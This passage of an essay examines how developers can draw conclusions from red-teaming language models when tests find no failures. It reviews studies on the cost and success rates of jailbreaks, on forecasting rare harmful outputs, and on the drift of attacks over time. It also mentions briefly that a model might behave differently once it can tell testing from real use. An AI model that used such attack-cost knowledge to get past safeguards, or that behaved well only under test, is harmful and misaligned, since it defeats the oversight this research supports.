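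A partial answer from a language model also gives an attacker more information than a flat refusal, and an adaptive attacker uses such differences to choose the next prompt. But a prompt doesn't divide neatly into parts that can be adjusted separately. A change that seems to bring the attacker closer may lead nowhere, so only experiments can show how much the feedback helps.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared two kinds of automated attack on nine small, openly available models. One revises the prompt after each response, while the other ignores the responses and works from a fixed list of formats. On all nine models, the attack that ignored feedback needed less computation to succeed on half of a standard set of harmful requests. Revising prompts takes computation, and these models failed so often that an attacker hardly needed feedback. Feedback should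 matter more when working prompts are too rare to find by luck.

### Measuring what it costs to break a system

If failure rates don't show how hard a search is, testers could try to measure the difficulty directly. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, wanted to measure security much as engineers measure reliability, but thought that time was usually the wrong scale. A system can run for years without a breach because nobody has attacked it. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, including money, time, skill, and practice on other systems. A developer could then estimate the average effort before a breach, or the chance that the system withstands a given amount of effort. To predict the number of breaches in a year, the developer would also need to know how much effort attackers will spend, which is hard to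 determine.

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, put the same idea in dollars. A system's "cost to break" is the lowest expected cost to anyone of discovering and exploiting a vulnerability in it. Schechter proposed measuring it with rewards. If somebody sells you a working attack on a product for $5,000, the cost to break is at most $5,000, since a criminal could have bought the same attack. If a developer offers $5,000 for every new vulnerability and fixes each one until the reports stop, the cost is at least $5,000. An unclaimed reward is a kind of clean sample, measured in dollars instead of prompts. It is convincing only if the people who could break the system hear about the offer and nobody else offers them more.

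Some testers of language models now report how much effort an attack takes as well as how often it succeeds. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests involving the misuse of biology. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known method, and more than seven hours to break the second with a new one. The two universal jailbreaks succeeded 98% and 89% of the time. Those rates make the second model look only slightly safer, although breaking it took about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than the expert.

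Such figures also depend on the kind of harm. For another model, the institute's experts took five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes to find one for a different kind of request. FAR.AI measures the cost of attacks in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Leaderboard* that this cost varies more than a hundredfold between leading models, though their tests leave out attacks that use a model's responses to guide the search.

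*TRACE* (2026) calculates the average cost of a successful attack by dividing the average amount spent per attempt by the success rate. If an attempt costs $2 and 1% of attempts succeed, a success costs $200 on average. After a clean sample, however, the observed success rate is zero, so the formula gives an infinite cost, which is no more believable than a failure rate of exactly zero.

The rule of three gives a more sensible answer. If *n* independent attempts cost *b* dollars each and all of them fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*. The lower limit on the cost of a success is therefore:

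*b* ÷ (3/*n*) = *nb*/3

The lower bound on the cost of a success is a third of what the testers spent. If the 3,000 prompts in the running example cost a dollar each, the developer can say that a success costs at least $1,000. The bound hardly changes if the prompts came from thirty campaigns of $100 each, because the total is the same. To show that a success costs at least $1 million, the developer would have to spend about $3 million on testing without a success.

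This limit applies only to attackers who make the same kinds of attempts as the testers, and other attacks can take far less computation. On one model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Ehghaghi and colleagues needed about 400 trillion operations per request to succeed half the time with one attack, and about 23 trillion with another. Testers who tried only the first would have overestimated the computation an attacker needs by a factor of 17.

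Their measure also includes the computation needed to run the target model, so a bigger model can seem harder to break merely because each response takes more computation. The attack that needs more computation took 20 times as much on this model as on one with half a billion parameters. But the bigger model takes about 14 times as much computation to run, which accounts for most of the difference.

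### Accidents and casual misuse

Most people who use a chatbot aren't searching for failures. Someone who wants help with a cover letter sends an ordinary prompt and takes whatever comes back, so the number of bad responses depends on how many such prompts people send and what share of them fail. Littlewood and colleagues likewise thought that the usual reliability engineering methods could handle accidental breaches, and proposed measuring effort only for deliberate ones. The failure rate is therefore the right measure for showing that failures are rare in ordinary use.

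The failure rate on hostile prompts is also the right measure for casual misuse, because it determines how often that misuse succeeds. Consider a teenager who asks once for something forbidden and gives up if refused. If 100,000 people do this in a day and the model fails on one hostile prompt in ten thousand, about ten of them will get what they asked for.

### Attackers with limited budgets

Schechter wrote, "Omnipotent adversaries don't break into systems, people do." If it costs $1,000 to break into a system, a thief won't do it to steal $100. Ehghaghi and colleagues similarly argue that developers should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, rather than impossible.

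Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defenses worked, not how hard they were to break. We therefore can't infer from the attacks' success rates how many real attackers would have the resources to do the same. However, Nasr and colleagues argue that if a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome a defense in a day, the defense isn't secure in the way a good cipher is.

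Attackers can also spread the cost of finding a method over many uses. Schechter points out that a defense that costs $1,000 to break no longer protects $100 if the thief can use the same method for ten thefts. Similarly, whoever finds a universal jailbreak can post it online, so thousands of people may benefit from one expensive search.

An attacker who can search only a little may still find a flaw if the system has many. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, the attacker, tests the program for 1,000 hours a year and can expect to find one bug. Brian, the defender, tests it for 10 million hours a year, yet Anderson gives him only a 10% chance of having found Paddy's bug. The chance is really about 1%, since 10 million is a hundredth of a billion. Anderson allows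 that Brian might do better if a single fix removed a large class of bugs.

But Brian finds thousands of bugs, and the argument depends on there being so many. If he had found none in 10 million hours, the rule of three would put the rate at no more than three bugs per 10 million hours. Paddy would then have at most a 0.03% chance of finding one in a year, if he searched the same way as Brian. A clean result can be very reassuring if the testers have searched much more than the attackers will.

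In the running example, by contrast, if only one in 100,000 of the billion daily prompts is hostile, attackers send 10,000 a day, more than three times as many as the testers sent altogether. Limited budgets therefore support only the conclusion that an attacker who uses methods like the testers' and whose budget is limited to a stated amount will probably not find a failure. They don't show that a determined attacker will not find one.

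### Searches without useful feedback

A thief who enters a wrong PIN at a cash machine learns only that it was wrong. If there are 10,000 possible PINs and the machine keeps the card after three wrong tries, a thief who guesses at random has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success. When an attacker has no clues about which inputs work, the chance of success depends on the share of inputs that work and the number of tries, so the failure rate matters again.

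This could still support the conclusion that a determined attacker will not find a failure, but only if failures are extremely rare or the developer strictly limits attempts. Finding no failures in 3,000 fairly drawn hostile prompts does not rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker who drew prompts in the same way and learned nothing from the responses would need only about 1,000 prompts, on average, to find a failure. The AI Security Institute mentions detecting and banning malicious users as a possible safeguard. If the developer banned each account after ten hostile prompts, this attacker would need about a hundred accounts, which would slow a determined attacker but hardly stop them.

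A developer also cannot fully control what attackers learn, because attackers can practice on openly available models. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared attacks on one such model and then used them, without further tuning, on another that stood in for a closed commercial system. The attacks succeeded 15% of the time.

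## The view that unseen failures can be forecast from the sample

A tester who sends each prompt once learns only whether one response was harmful. A refusal may come from a model that would refuse that prompt every time or from one that would comply once in 200 tries, and a count of failures doesn't distinguish the two. Some researchers use such differences to forecast unseen failures. They assume that the rarest cases follow a regular pattern, fit the pattern to the sample, and extend it. Williams and Stove instead rely on the sample's failure rate being close to the population's.

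The forecast then depends on whether the pattern continues beyond the sample. Researchers can partly check this by forecasting from a small part of a large set of tests and comparing the forecast with the results of the rest.

### Prompts that nearly fail

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) begin with the elicitation probability, the chance that any one response to a fixed prompt shows a given behavior. In the Claude 2 tests that Kaur describes, about half of the responses to one prompt went wrong, so its elicitation probability was about 0.5. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found that many prompts that look harmless after one response have small but nonzero elicitation probabilities.

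Suppose testers have 1,000 prompts. The worst is roughly a one-in-1,000 prompt, and the tenth worst is roughly a one-in-100 prompt. Users who send a million prompts will probably send a one-in-a-million prompt, which the testers are unlikely to have tried. But if elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way from the one-in-100 prompt to the one-in-1,000 prompt, the testers can estimate how bad the one-in-a-million prompt will be.

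The researchers call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method:

1. Measure the elicitation probability, *p*, of every test prompt.
2. Turn each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which is higher for prompts that are closer to failing.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each prompt is, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts that users will send.

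If *p*(*n*) is the elicitation probability of the one-in-*n* prompt, a straight line on this plot means that:

−log *p*(*n*) = *k* × *n*^(−*d*)

The constants *k* and *d* come from the fitted line. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −log *p* shrinks by a constant factor. In the invented example below, it halves. The testers measured the first two rows and forecast the rest.

| Number of prompts | −log *p* (base 10) | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
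|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 32% |

If these testers sent each of their 1,000 prompts once, they would almost certainly get a clean sample. Yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will fail about one time in ten.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. In one of them, named after Emil Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of values above a threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow this pattern. They argue by analogy with training, where a model's errors shrink predictably as developers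 use more computation, because trying more prompts is also a kind of optimization. The analogy is a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the line will stay straight.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They calculated how likely each of four Anthropic models was to respond with one particular harmful statement. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they could calculate this directly, even when the probability was far too small to measure by collecting responses. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among another 10,000 to 90,000.

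The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give a developer false confidence.

Some forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. These misses matter less than their size suggests, because most of the probabilities were tiny. A forecast of one in a trillion is wrong by a factor of 1,000 if the truth is one in a billion, but the prompt is unlikely to cause trouble either way. In absolute terms, the average error was below two percentage points.

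Increasing the test set from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduced the typical error factor nearly fivefold, whereas the bell-curve method barely improved. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

They also forecast what share of prompts would exceed a threshold, such as an elicitation probability of 0.5, when too few test prompts had exceeded it to measure that share directly. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, compared with a factor of 2,000 to 11,000 for the bell curve. A small error in how a bell curve describes the worst prompts can produce a very large error in its estimate of how often they occur.

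A developer may care less about the worst prompt than about whether any failure happens. If users send 10,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a failure, there is a 63% chance of at least one, even though no single prompt looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their own data. With 1,000 test prompts, their forecasts of this combined risk were typically off by a factor of 20, compared with more than 300 for forecasts based on the bell curve.

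The method also worked on behavior that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers generated about 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a business might give a model, and asked the model multiple-choice questions on topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by about five percentage points on average. They caution that a model may act differently when it isn't choosing between two written options.

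All these tests assume that the prompts in the test and in deployment come from the same distribution and differ only in number. The attackers in them don't adjust their prompts to the model's responses. The deployments were also at most about a thousand times as large as the test sets, whereas getting from 3,000 prompts to a billion means extending the line more than 300,000-fold. Jones and colleagues expect this to need only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but they didn't have the resources to check. A line fitted to ten points can also change slope a good deal if one of the ten is unusual.

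### What elicitation probabilities add to a clean sample

The developer in the running example sent each of its 3,000 prompts once, so it has 3,000 zeros and no elicitation probabilities to forecast from. It could still collect them, for example by calculating the probability of a particular harmful output, as Jones and colleagues did. But the developer must choose that output in advance, and a model can express the same dangerous information in many other ways.

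The alternative is to collect many responses to each prompt. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, taking 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts per topic. The method needs ten usable scores, and a prompt with no observed failures has none, so when fewer than ten prompts on a topic had produced any failures, they took 500 responses to each instead. When every test prompt failed less than half the time but some later prompt failed more than half the time, the method correctly predicted such a failure rate in 75% of cases.

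The method can therefore find a warning in a sample that was clean on the first pass. If the sample stays clean after 500 responses to each prompt, the developer has nothing to fit a line to. The rule of three would put an upper bound of 0.6% on each prompt's elicitation probability, but the developer would still not know how quickly the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of prompts grows.

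### Trying the same request again and again

An attacker who wants one particular piece of forbidden help will keep asking for it. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how far this persistence pays. They use ASR@*n*, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of *n* attempts succeeds. (ASR stands for attack success rate.)

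The number of requests that would succeed with more attempts depends on how difficulty varies between requests. Suppose testers make 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, and 40 of the requests succeed at least once. If all the requests were equally hard, each batch of 100 attempts per request would leave 60% of the remaining requests unbroken, and 99.4% would have succeeded after 1,000 attempts at each. If the 60 requests that survived the first batch were impossible to break, the figure would stay at 40%.

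Feng and colleagues describe this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Let θ be the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all *N* of them fail with a probability of (1 − θ)^*N*. Averaging this over all the requests gives approximately *C* × *N*^(−α) when *N* is large, where *C* depends only on α and β. Dividing the result for *N* attempts by the result for *n* attempts removes *C*:

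(1 − ASR@*N*) / (1 − ASR@*n*) = (*n*/*N*)^α

Rearranging this gives the forecasting rule:

ASR@*N* = 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*)(*n*/*N*)^α

In the example, ASR@100 is 40%. If α is 0.3, ASR@1,000 is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3. Since 0.1^0.3 is almost exactly one half, the forecast is about 70%. Half of the requests that had not succeeded after 100 attempts would succeed within 1,000. By 10,000 attempts, the forecast would be 85%.

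A small α means that many requests are very hard to break, so success rises slowly. (One passage in the paper reverses this, but the formula is clear.) To estimate α, testers count the successful attempts for each request and find the values of α and β that make those counts most likely.

The researchers tested 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, using three automated attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automated judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests so that they would know the true success rates. Using only 100 attempts per request, they forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

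The baseline takes each request's observed success rate as its true one. It therefore wrongly treats a clean record as proof of safety. A request that never succeeded in 100 attempts counts as impossible, although its true success rate might be 1 in 500. In one combination, 92.6% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts, while the baseline forecast 77.2% and the beta model forecast 89.4%.

A developer can also use the rule to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to succeed on 95% of requests. Feng and colleagues forecast 466 attempts for one combination, where the true number was 484, and 382 for another, where it was 320. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change as attempts increase. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a comparison based on single attempts would have misidentified the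 more serious threat.

The beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. The forecasts were still fairly accurate in the other three, but nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, so they understated the risk. The main tests extrapolated the data only tenfold. The researchers didn't test the most expensive models or claim to have used the strongest attacks.

Another difficulty is that the basic model's beta distribution gives no request a success rate of exactly zero, so every request succeeds eventually if the attacker keeps trying. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of requests is unbreakable, so the overall success rate levels off at 1 − π. But after 100 failed attempts, an evaluator cannot tell whether a request is unbreakable or would succeed on the thousandth attempt.

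This makes the method almost useless for an entirely clean record. It can forecast what share of the surviving requests will eventually succeed only because successes on other requests show how much difficulty varies. If no attempt at any request has succeeded, the data fit best when every success rate is zero, and α can't be estimated. Letting α shrink to zero produces a forecast of no successes, however many attempts the attacker makes. Borrowing α from the combinations in which the beta distribution fitted, where it ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, produces forecasts that depend entirely on the borrowed value, from 29% to 96% at 1,000 attempts.

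### Counting what testers have seen only once

A third approach comes from wartime codebreaking and ecology. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* starts its history with Alan Turing and the German Enigma machine. I. J. Good, who worked with Turing, published what is now called the Good–Turing estimate in 1953.

Suppose you catch 1,000 insects, and 30 of them belong to species that you caught only once. If you pick one of the 1,000 at random, its species is missing from the other 999 only if it is one of those 30, which has a 3% chance. If you caught the insects independently and under the same conditions, the next one you catch is in much the same position as the one you picked, so it has about a 3% chance of belonging to a species you haven't seen.

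The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next draw will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of draws. It requires no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common they are, but its guarantee is loose for small samples. By a formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the estimate from 3,000 independent draws is within about nine percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time, though it is usually much closer.

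In *STADS*, Marcel Böhme applied the estimate to fuzzing, or testing a program with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Hamlet and Taylor had argued that no matter how long a fuzzer runs without finding a vulnerability, nobody can say with any confidence that none exists. Böhme thought ecologists had already solved a similar problem, since they regularly estimate how many species they have missed.

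Applying Good–Turing to failures alone doesn't work for a clean record. Testers who have seen no failures have seen no kind of failure exactly once, so the estimate is zero whether they tried three prompts or 3,000. Böhme therefore counted the paths that inputs take through the program's code, whether or not anything goes wrong. If no input has crashed the program so far, any crash would be a new kind of event, so the chance of a new kind of event is an upper limit on the chance of a crash.

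His main example is a week-long test of a widely used program for reading images. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had generated 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives about a 7 in a million chance that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours, 95 such paths remained, and the chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million.

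If the inputs were independent draws, the rule of three would put the crash rate below about 5 in 100 million after 63.6 million clean inputs, a limit roughly 150 times lower than the Good–Turing figure at the same point. Good–Turing adds information about the search. If two tests of the same length are both crash-free but only one is still finding new paths every minute, a tester has more reason to continue that one.

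Böhme also estimated how many paths were left to find, using the numbers of paths seen once and twice. After 12 hours, the estimated total was about 6,400. After 24 hours, it was about 5,200, a few percent below the 5,392 paths the fuzzer had found by the end of the week. These figures cover only the inputs that the fuzzer could generate from its starting files, so they can't reveal crashes that only other inputs would cause.

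### Searches that learn

The argument about the bag of insects requires every draw to come from the same distribution. Most modern fuzzers break this condition by design. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it to make further inputs that may also reach new code. The chance of finding a particular bug then rises as the search goes on, so estimates of that chance from earlier results are too low. Researchers call this adaptive bias.

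Such a forecast can be badly wrong, as the lock with 20 clicking dials shows. Suppose the attacker needed all 50 tries for each of the first 19 dials, so the lock is still shut after 950 tries. Only one dial is left, so the lock is certain to open within the next 50. Somebody who treated the 950 tries as independent draws would apply the rule of three and conclude that each try has at most a 0.3% chance of opening the lock, and that 50 more tries would therefore succeed at most about 15% of the time.

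Böhme reported in 2018 that his estimates performed well even with a fuzzer that learns. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimates are systematically and substantially too low for such fuzzers. An engineer who stopped testing when the estimated risk reached an acceptable level might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk reached it. Böhme and his colleagues proposed two new kinds of estimate to deal with the problem.

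In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) compared these estimates on eight real programs. The reset estimate, which counts only what the fuzzer has found since it last kept a new input, was too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average. An error in that direction may lead a developer to release a dangerous program. The mean local estimate, which treats the alterations of each kept input as a separate search and combines the results, was too high by a factor of about 70, which wastes testing time.

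Lee and Böhme also corrected a different error, which makes the Good–Turing estimate too high even when the search doesn't learn. One run of a program can enter a rarely used part of the code and reach a thousand new pieces of code at once. In their invented example, this happens on the hundredth run, after which 1,021 pieces have been reached exactly once. Dividing by 100 runs gives an impossible probability of 10.21. They instead count the runs that reached at least one of these pieces, which gives three runs out of 100, or 3%.

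This correction made a large difference for searches that don't learn. On SQLite, a database program, the true chance of reaching new code fell to 1 in 1,000 after about six minutes. An engineer using the corrected estimate would have stopped after seven minutes, while one using ordinary Good–Turing would have continued for almost six hours.

The correction helped less when the fuzzer learned. It reduced the mean local estimate's average error from a factor of about 70 to about 33, and the corrected estimate was within a factor of ten of the truth on only two of the eight programs. This is partly because the method gives each newly kept input a high chance of leading to something new until the fuzzer has tried it.

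Even a perfect estimate of the chance of new behavior would usually be far above the chance of a bug. On four programs with known bugs, Lee and Böhme found that the corrected estimate was off by 38 to 348 times the true risk of finding a new bug, and the ordinary estimate by 124 to 3,557 times. When no behavior has come up exactly once, they replace the zero count with a one. For 3,000 prompts, this would give an estimate of 1 in 3,000, but that figure comes from a convention, not from anything the testers observed.

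One proposed solution is to wait until the search has learned everything it can. Some researchers think this point arrives when the number of things seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. Böhme's image program had not reached it after a day, when 95 things had been seen once and 42 twice. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test the idea by running fuzzers with and without learning on the same programs, and by building artificial programs where they know how much code a fuzzer can reach. They have published the plan but no results, and they allow that adaptive bias might level off or increase again during a test.

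### Applying this to prompts

A red team has no program paths to count, so it would have to sort the model's responses into kinds. Suppose the developer does this for its 3,000 clean responses and finds 60 kinds that occurred exactly once. If the prompts were independent draws, the next one would have about a 60 in 3,000, or 2%, chance of producing a new kind of response. Most new kinds would presumably be harmless.

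The estimate depends heavily on how finely the developer sorts the responses. If every difference in wording counts as a new kind, nearly all 3,000 responses are unique and the estimate is close to 100%. If the only kinds are "harmful" and "acceptable", the estimate is zero. Program paths have the advantage that a computer can record them automatically, but programmers must still decide which differences between paths to count.

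*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance of a kind of failure not yet seen. Unlike the rule of three, this limit remains valid whenever testers decide to stop. It also held up in experiments that used a language model to sort failures in a second way, and in experiments that counted a failure as new if its description was not similar enough to earlier ones. These checks make the choice of categories less worrying, but some choices will still be more useful to a developer than others.

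The most useful categories for a clean sample would sort responses by how close they came to being harmful. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which uses a refinement of Good–Turing to estimate how much of a language model's knowledge has not yet appeared in its outputs, describes rarely seen items as "near misses" because they almost went unobserved. A red team can also record near misses in the everyday sense, such as a refusal that gives away part of the answer. If a judge grades responses from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counts as a failure, a clean sample may still contain many 3s and 4s. A sample of all 1s is more reassuring, but a report of "no failures" would fit both samples.

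Red-teamers who revise each prompt after seeing the last response create the same adaptive bias as a fuzzer that learns. Treating each independent campaign as one trial, as Kaur does, can avoid this. Lee and Böhme's correction then applies, with campaigns in place of runs. If 12 of the developer's 30 campaigns each produced at least one kind of response that no other campaign did, the next campaign would have about a 40% chance of producing a new kind of response. The exact version of the rule of three already limits the next campaign's chance of finding a failure to 9.5%, and the 40% estimate doesn't improve on that limit. It does show that the testers are still some way from seeing every kind of response that campaigns like theirs can produce.

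## Which prompts the sample is supposed to represent

Every limit and forecast so far applies to some population of prompts, and the developer has to say which one. Williams's premise that most large samples match their population is true of any finite population, so it can't be used to choose between them. The choice is easy with ravens, but with prompts there are three obvious candidates: every prompt that anyone could write, the prompts that people will send after release, and the testers' prompts and later prompts combined.

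### Every possible prompt

The testers' 3,000 prompts belong to the set of all possible strings up to some length. That set is finite, as Williams's argument requires, but nearly all the strings in it are gibberish.

Suppose, generously, that 1,000 of the 100,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary would make sense at each position of a twenty-token string. Then 10⁶⁰ of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings, or one in 10⁴⁰, make sense. A model that failed on every meaningful prompt and never on gibberish would have that same failure rate, so a low failure rate in this population should not reassure anyone. The sample also fails the no-known-bias condition, because we know the testers wrote meaningful prompts.

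Leaving out the gibberish doesn't solve the problem, because each remaining prompt still counts once, however often people use it. Suppose users send a million prompts, made up of one common greeting sent 999,001 times and 999 other prompts sent once each. If the model fails only on the greeting, it fails on 0.1% of the distinct prompts but 99.9% of the prompts sent. If it fails on everything except the greeting, the two percentages are reversed.

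We can avoid this by counting each time somebody sends a prompt, instead of counting different texts. A greeting that users send 999,001 times then counts as 999,001 members of the population. The running example already does this by treating a billion prompts a day as a population of a billion.

Weighting by use also lets us ask how much of the traffic a sample barely covers. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the Good–Turing estimate to measure this. They estimate the total probability of all the kinds of case that appear in a sample fewer than a chosen number of times. For a sample of 275 hospital admissions, they estimated that kinds of case appearing fewer than five times accounted for about 95% of the probability. They also suggest weighting each kind by how much a failure would matter, which would stop a developer from neglecting requests for weapons advice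 merely because they are rare.

A red team can't use this method on its own prompts to find gaps in its coverage of users' prompts. The method assumes independent draws from the traffic being studied, so applying it to the testers' prompts would reveal only what the testers rarely try.

### Prompts sent after release

The developer mostly cares about the prompts that people will send once the model is public. Nearly all large subsets of those prompts match the whole, but the testers' prompts are not one of those subsets, because the testers sent them before release. The proportional syllogism needs the premise that the test prompts are a large sample from that population, which is false. Three million test prompts would have the same problem as 3,000.

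Some users will later send exactly the same words as a tester. If the population consists of texts, a few of the testers' prompts may therefore belong to it, but each text counts only once, however often it is sent. If the population consists of occasions on which a prompt is sent, a user who repeats a tester's words adds a new member. The model may also respond differently to that user, because it generates text partly at random and the earlier conversation may differ.

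The test can still be useful. People learn about next year's cars by crash-testing this year's, but they rely on a belief that the two sets of cars are alike. A developer likewise needs Kaur's assumption linking *Q* to *P*, which counting subsets doesn't supply.

### Tests and later prompts together

The developer could instead define the population as the 3,000 test prompts plus the billion that users send on the first day. The test prompts would then be a subset of the population, but they would also be its earliest 3,000 members, whichever prompts the testers chose.

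In *Some remarks on the Rationality of Induction*, Indurkhya argues that this kind of sample can't support a conclusion about the whole population. He considers samples from a predetermined part of a longer interval, such as the first few days of a year. However large the sample, he argues, a generalized version of Goodman's "grue" paradox undermines the conclusion. "Grue" describes things that are green until some date and blue afterwards.

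Similarly, call a prompt "clean-until-launch" if somebody sends it before release and the model handles it acceptably, or if somebody sends it after release and the model fails. All 3,000 test prompts got acceptable responses before release, so all 3,000 are also clean-until-launch. Williams's argument applies equally well to both properties. It implies that the model probably handles at least 97% of the combined population acceptably, and that at least 97% of that population is probably clean-until-launch. But nearly all of the population comes after release, so the second conclusion means that the model will fail on about 97% of users' prompts.

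The arithmetic about subsets is correct. At least 90.7% of samples match the population on each property, so at least 81.4% match on both. The testers' sample can't match on both. It consists entirely of test prompts, though most samples of 3,000 from this population contain none. This makes it completely unrepresentative with respect to date, and whether a prompt is clean-until-launch depends on the date. A random sample from the whole population would almost certainly have consisted of users' prompts, and would have shown whether the model kept behaving well after release. This connects the paradox to the dispute about fair drawing.

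Campbell and Franklin reply to Indurkhya's point about intervals, though they don't discuss "grue". By his standard, they say, anyone generalizing about ravens from 8000 BC to AD 12,000 would have to observe ravens spread evenly over those 20,000 years. They see no reason, before any experience, to expect things close together in space or time to be less representative than things far apart. Someone who does expect this must have learned it from experience, and then we already have reason to be careful under the no-known-bias condition.

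Campbell and Franklin also think that experience with local samples is mostly reassuring. Such samples have misled people about the color of swans and the opinions of voters, but not about whether snow is white or fire burns. They would therefore reduce their confidence only slightly when a sample comes from one place or time, and mainly when it concerns animals or people.

This is a good answer to anyone who distrusts early samples merely because they are early. But it doesn't explain why we should generalize from "acceptable" rather than "clean-until-launch", since all our experience of snow and fire also comes from the early part of a longer interval. In practice nobody expects the laws of nature to change when a model is released, but the model's behavior might if it can tell a test from ordinary use.

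### Whether changing attacks are a reason for doubt

Campbell and Franklin ask for a positive reason to think a sample unrepresentative, but they accept a fairly vague one. Attackers' habit of changing their methods is a more definite reason. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) compiled 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a jailbreak detector on the first month's data and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

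Someone who tested this detector at the start and assumed the result would hold all year would have underestimated the later miss rate by a factor of more than 25. This is the kind of experience that Campbell and Franklin require. A reader who knows about it can't ignore the date of a red team's sample, just as they couldn't ignore that a dog had been trained to avoid red balls.

However, it justifies only limited doubt. The detector still caught more than 94% of attacks at the end. The attacks also changed slowly enough for a detector to keep up by retraining every week on its own judgments, without new human labels. At a strict limit on false alarms, this retraining cut the share of missed attacks from 4% to 0.3%. A clean result on hostile prompts might therefore remain informative for weeks or months, and the developer should record its date.

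The study also has gaps. Because privacy rules kept Piet and colleagues from using chatbot companies' own records, they took their attacks from collections of shared jailbreaks and estimated each one's popularity from votes on one website. They left out attacks that span several turns of conversation, and assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. They also measured a detector's mistakes rather than a chatbot's harmful responses.

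Campbell and Franklin point out that we can discover that a narrow sample misleads us only by collecting a wider one, which we can then use instead. That is reasonable for swans, but a developer gets the wider sample only after release, when some users may already have received harmful responses.

### How far benchmarks are from users' prompts

Test prompts can differ from users' prompts in ways other than date. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. She measured similarity by shared words and with a neural network that places prompts with similar meanings close together.

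| Comparison | By shared words | By neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with users' queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

On both measures, prompts within the same benchmark resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble users' queries. Two further statistical tests confirmed the separation. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from users' queries, so we can't assume that two benchmarks together represent the range of what users send.

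The gap is not surprising, because requests for help with crimes have more in common with each other than with a mixture of homework, recipes and cover letters. Two randomly chosen user queries might also have as little in common as a user query and a benchmark prompt. Similarity of wording is an imperfect guide to how a model will respond, since a small change to a prompt can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Still, a developer who wants to use AdvBench to show that failures are rare in ordinary use should explain why such different prompts are good evidence.

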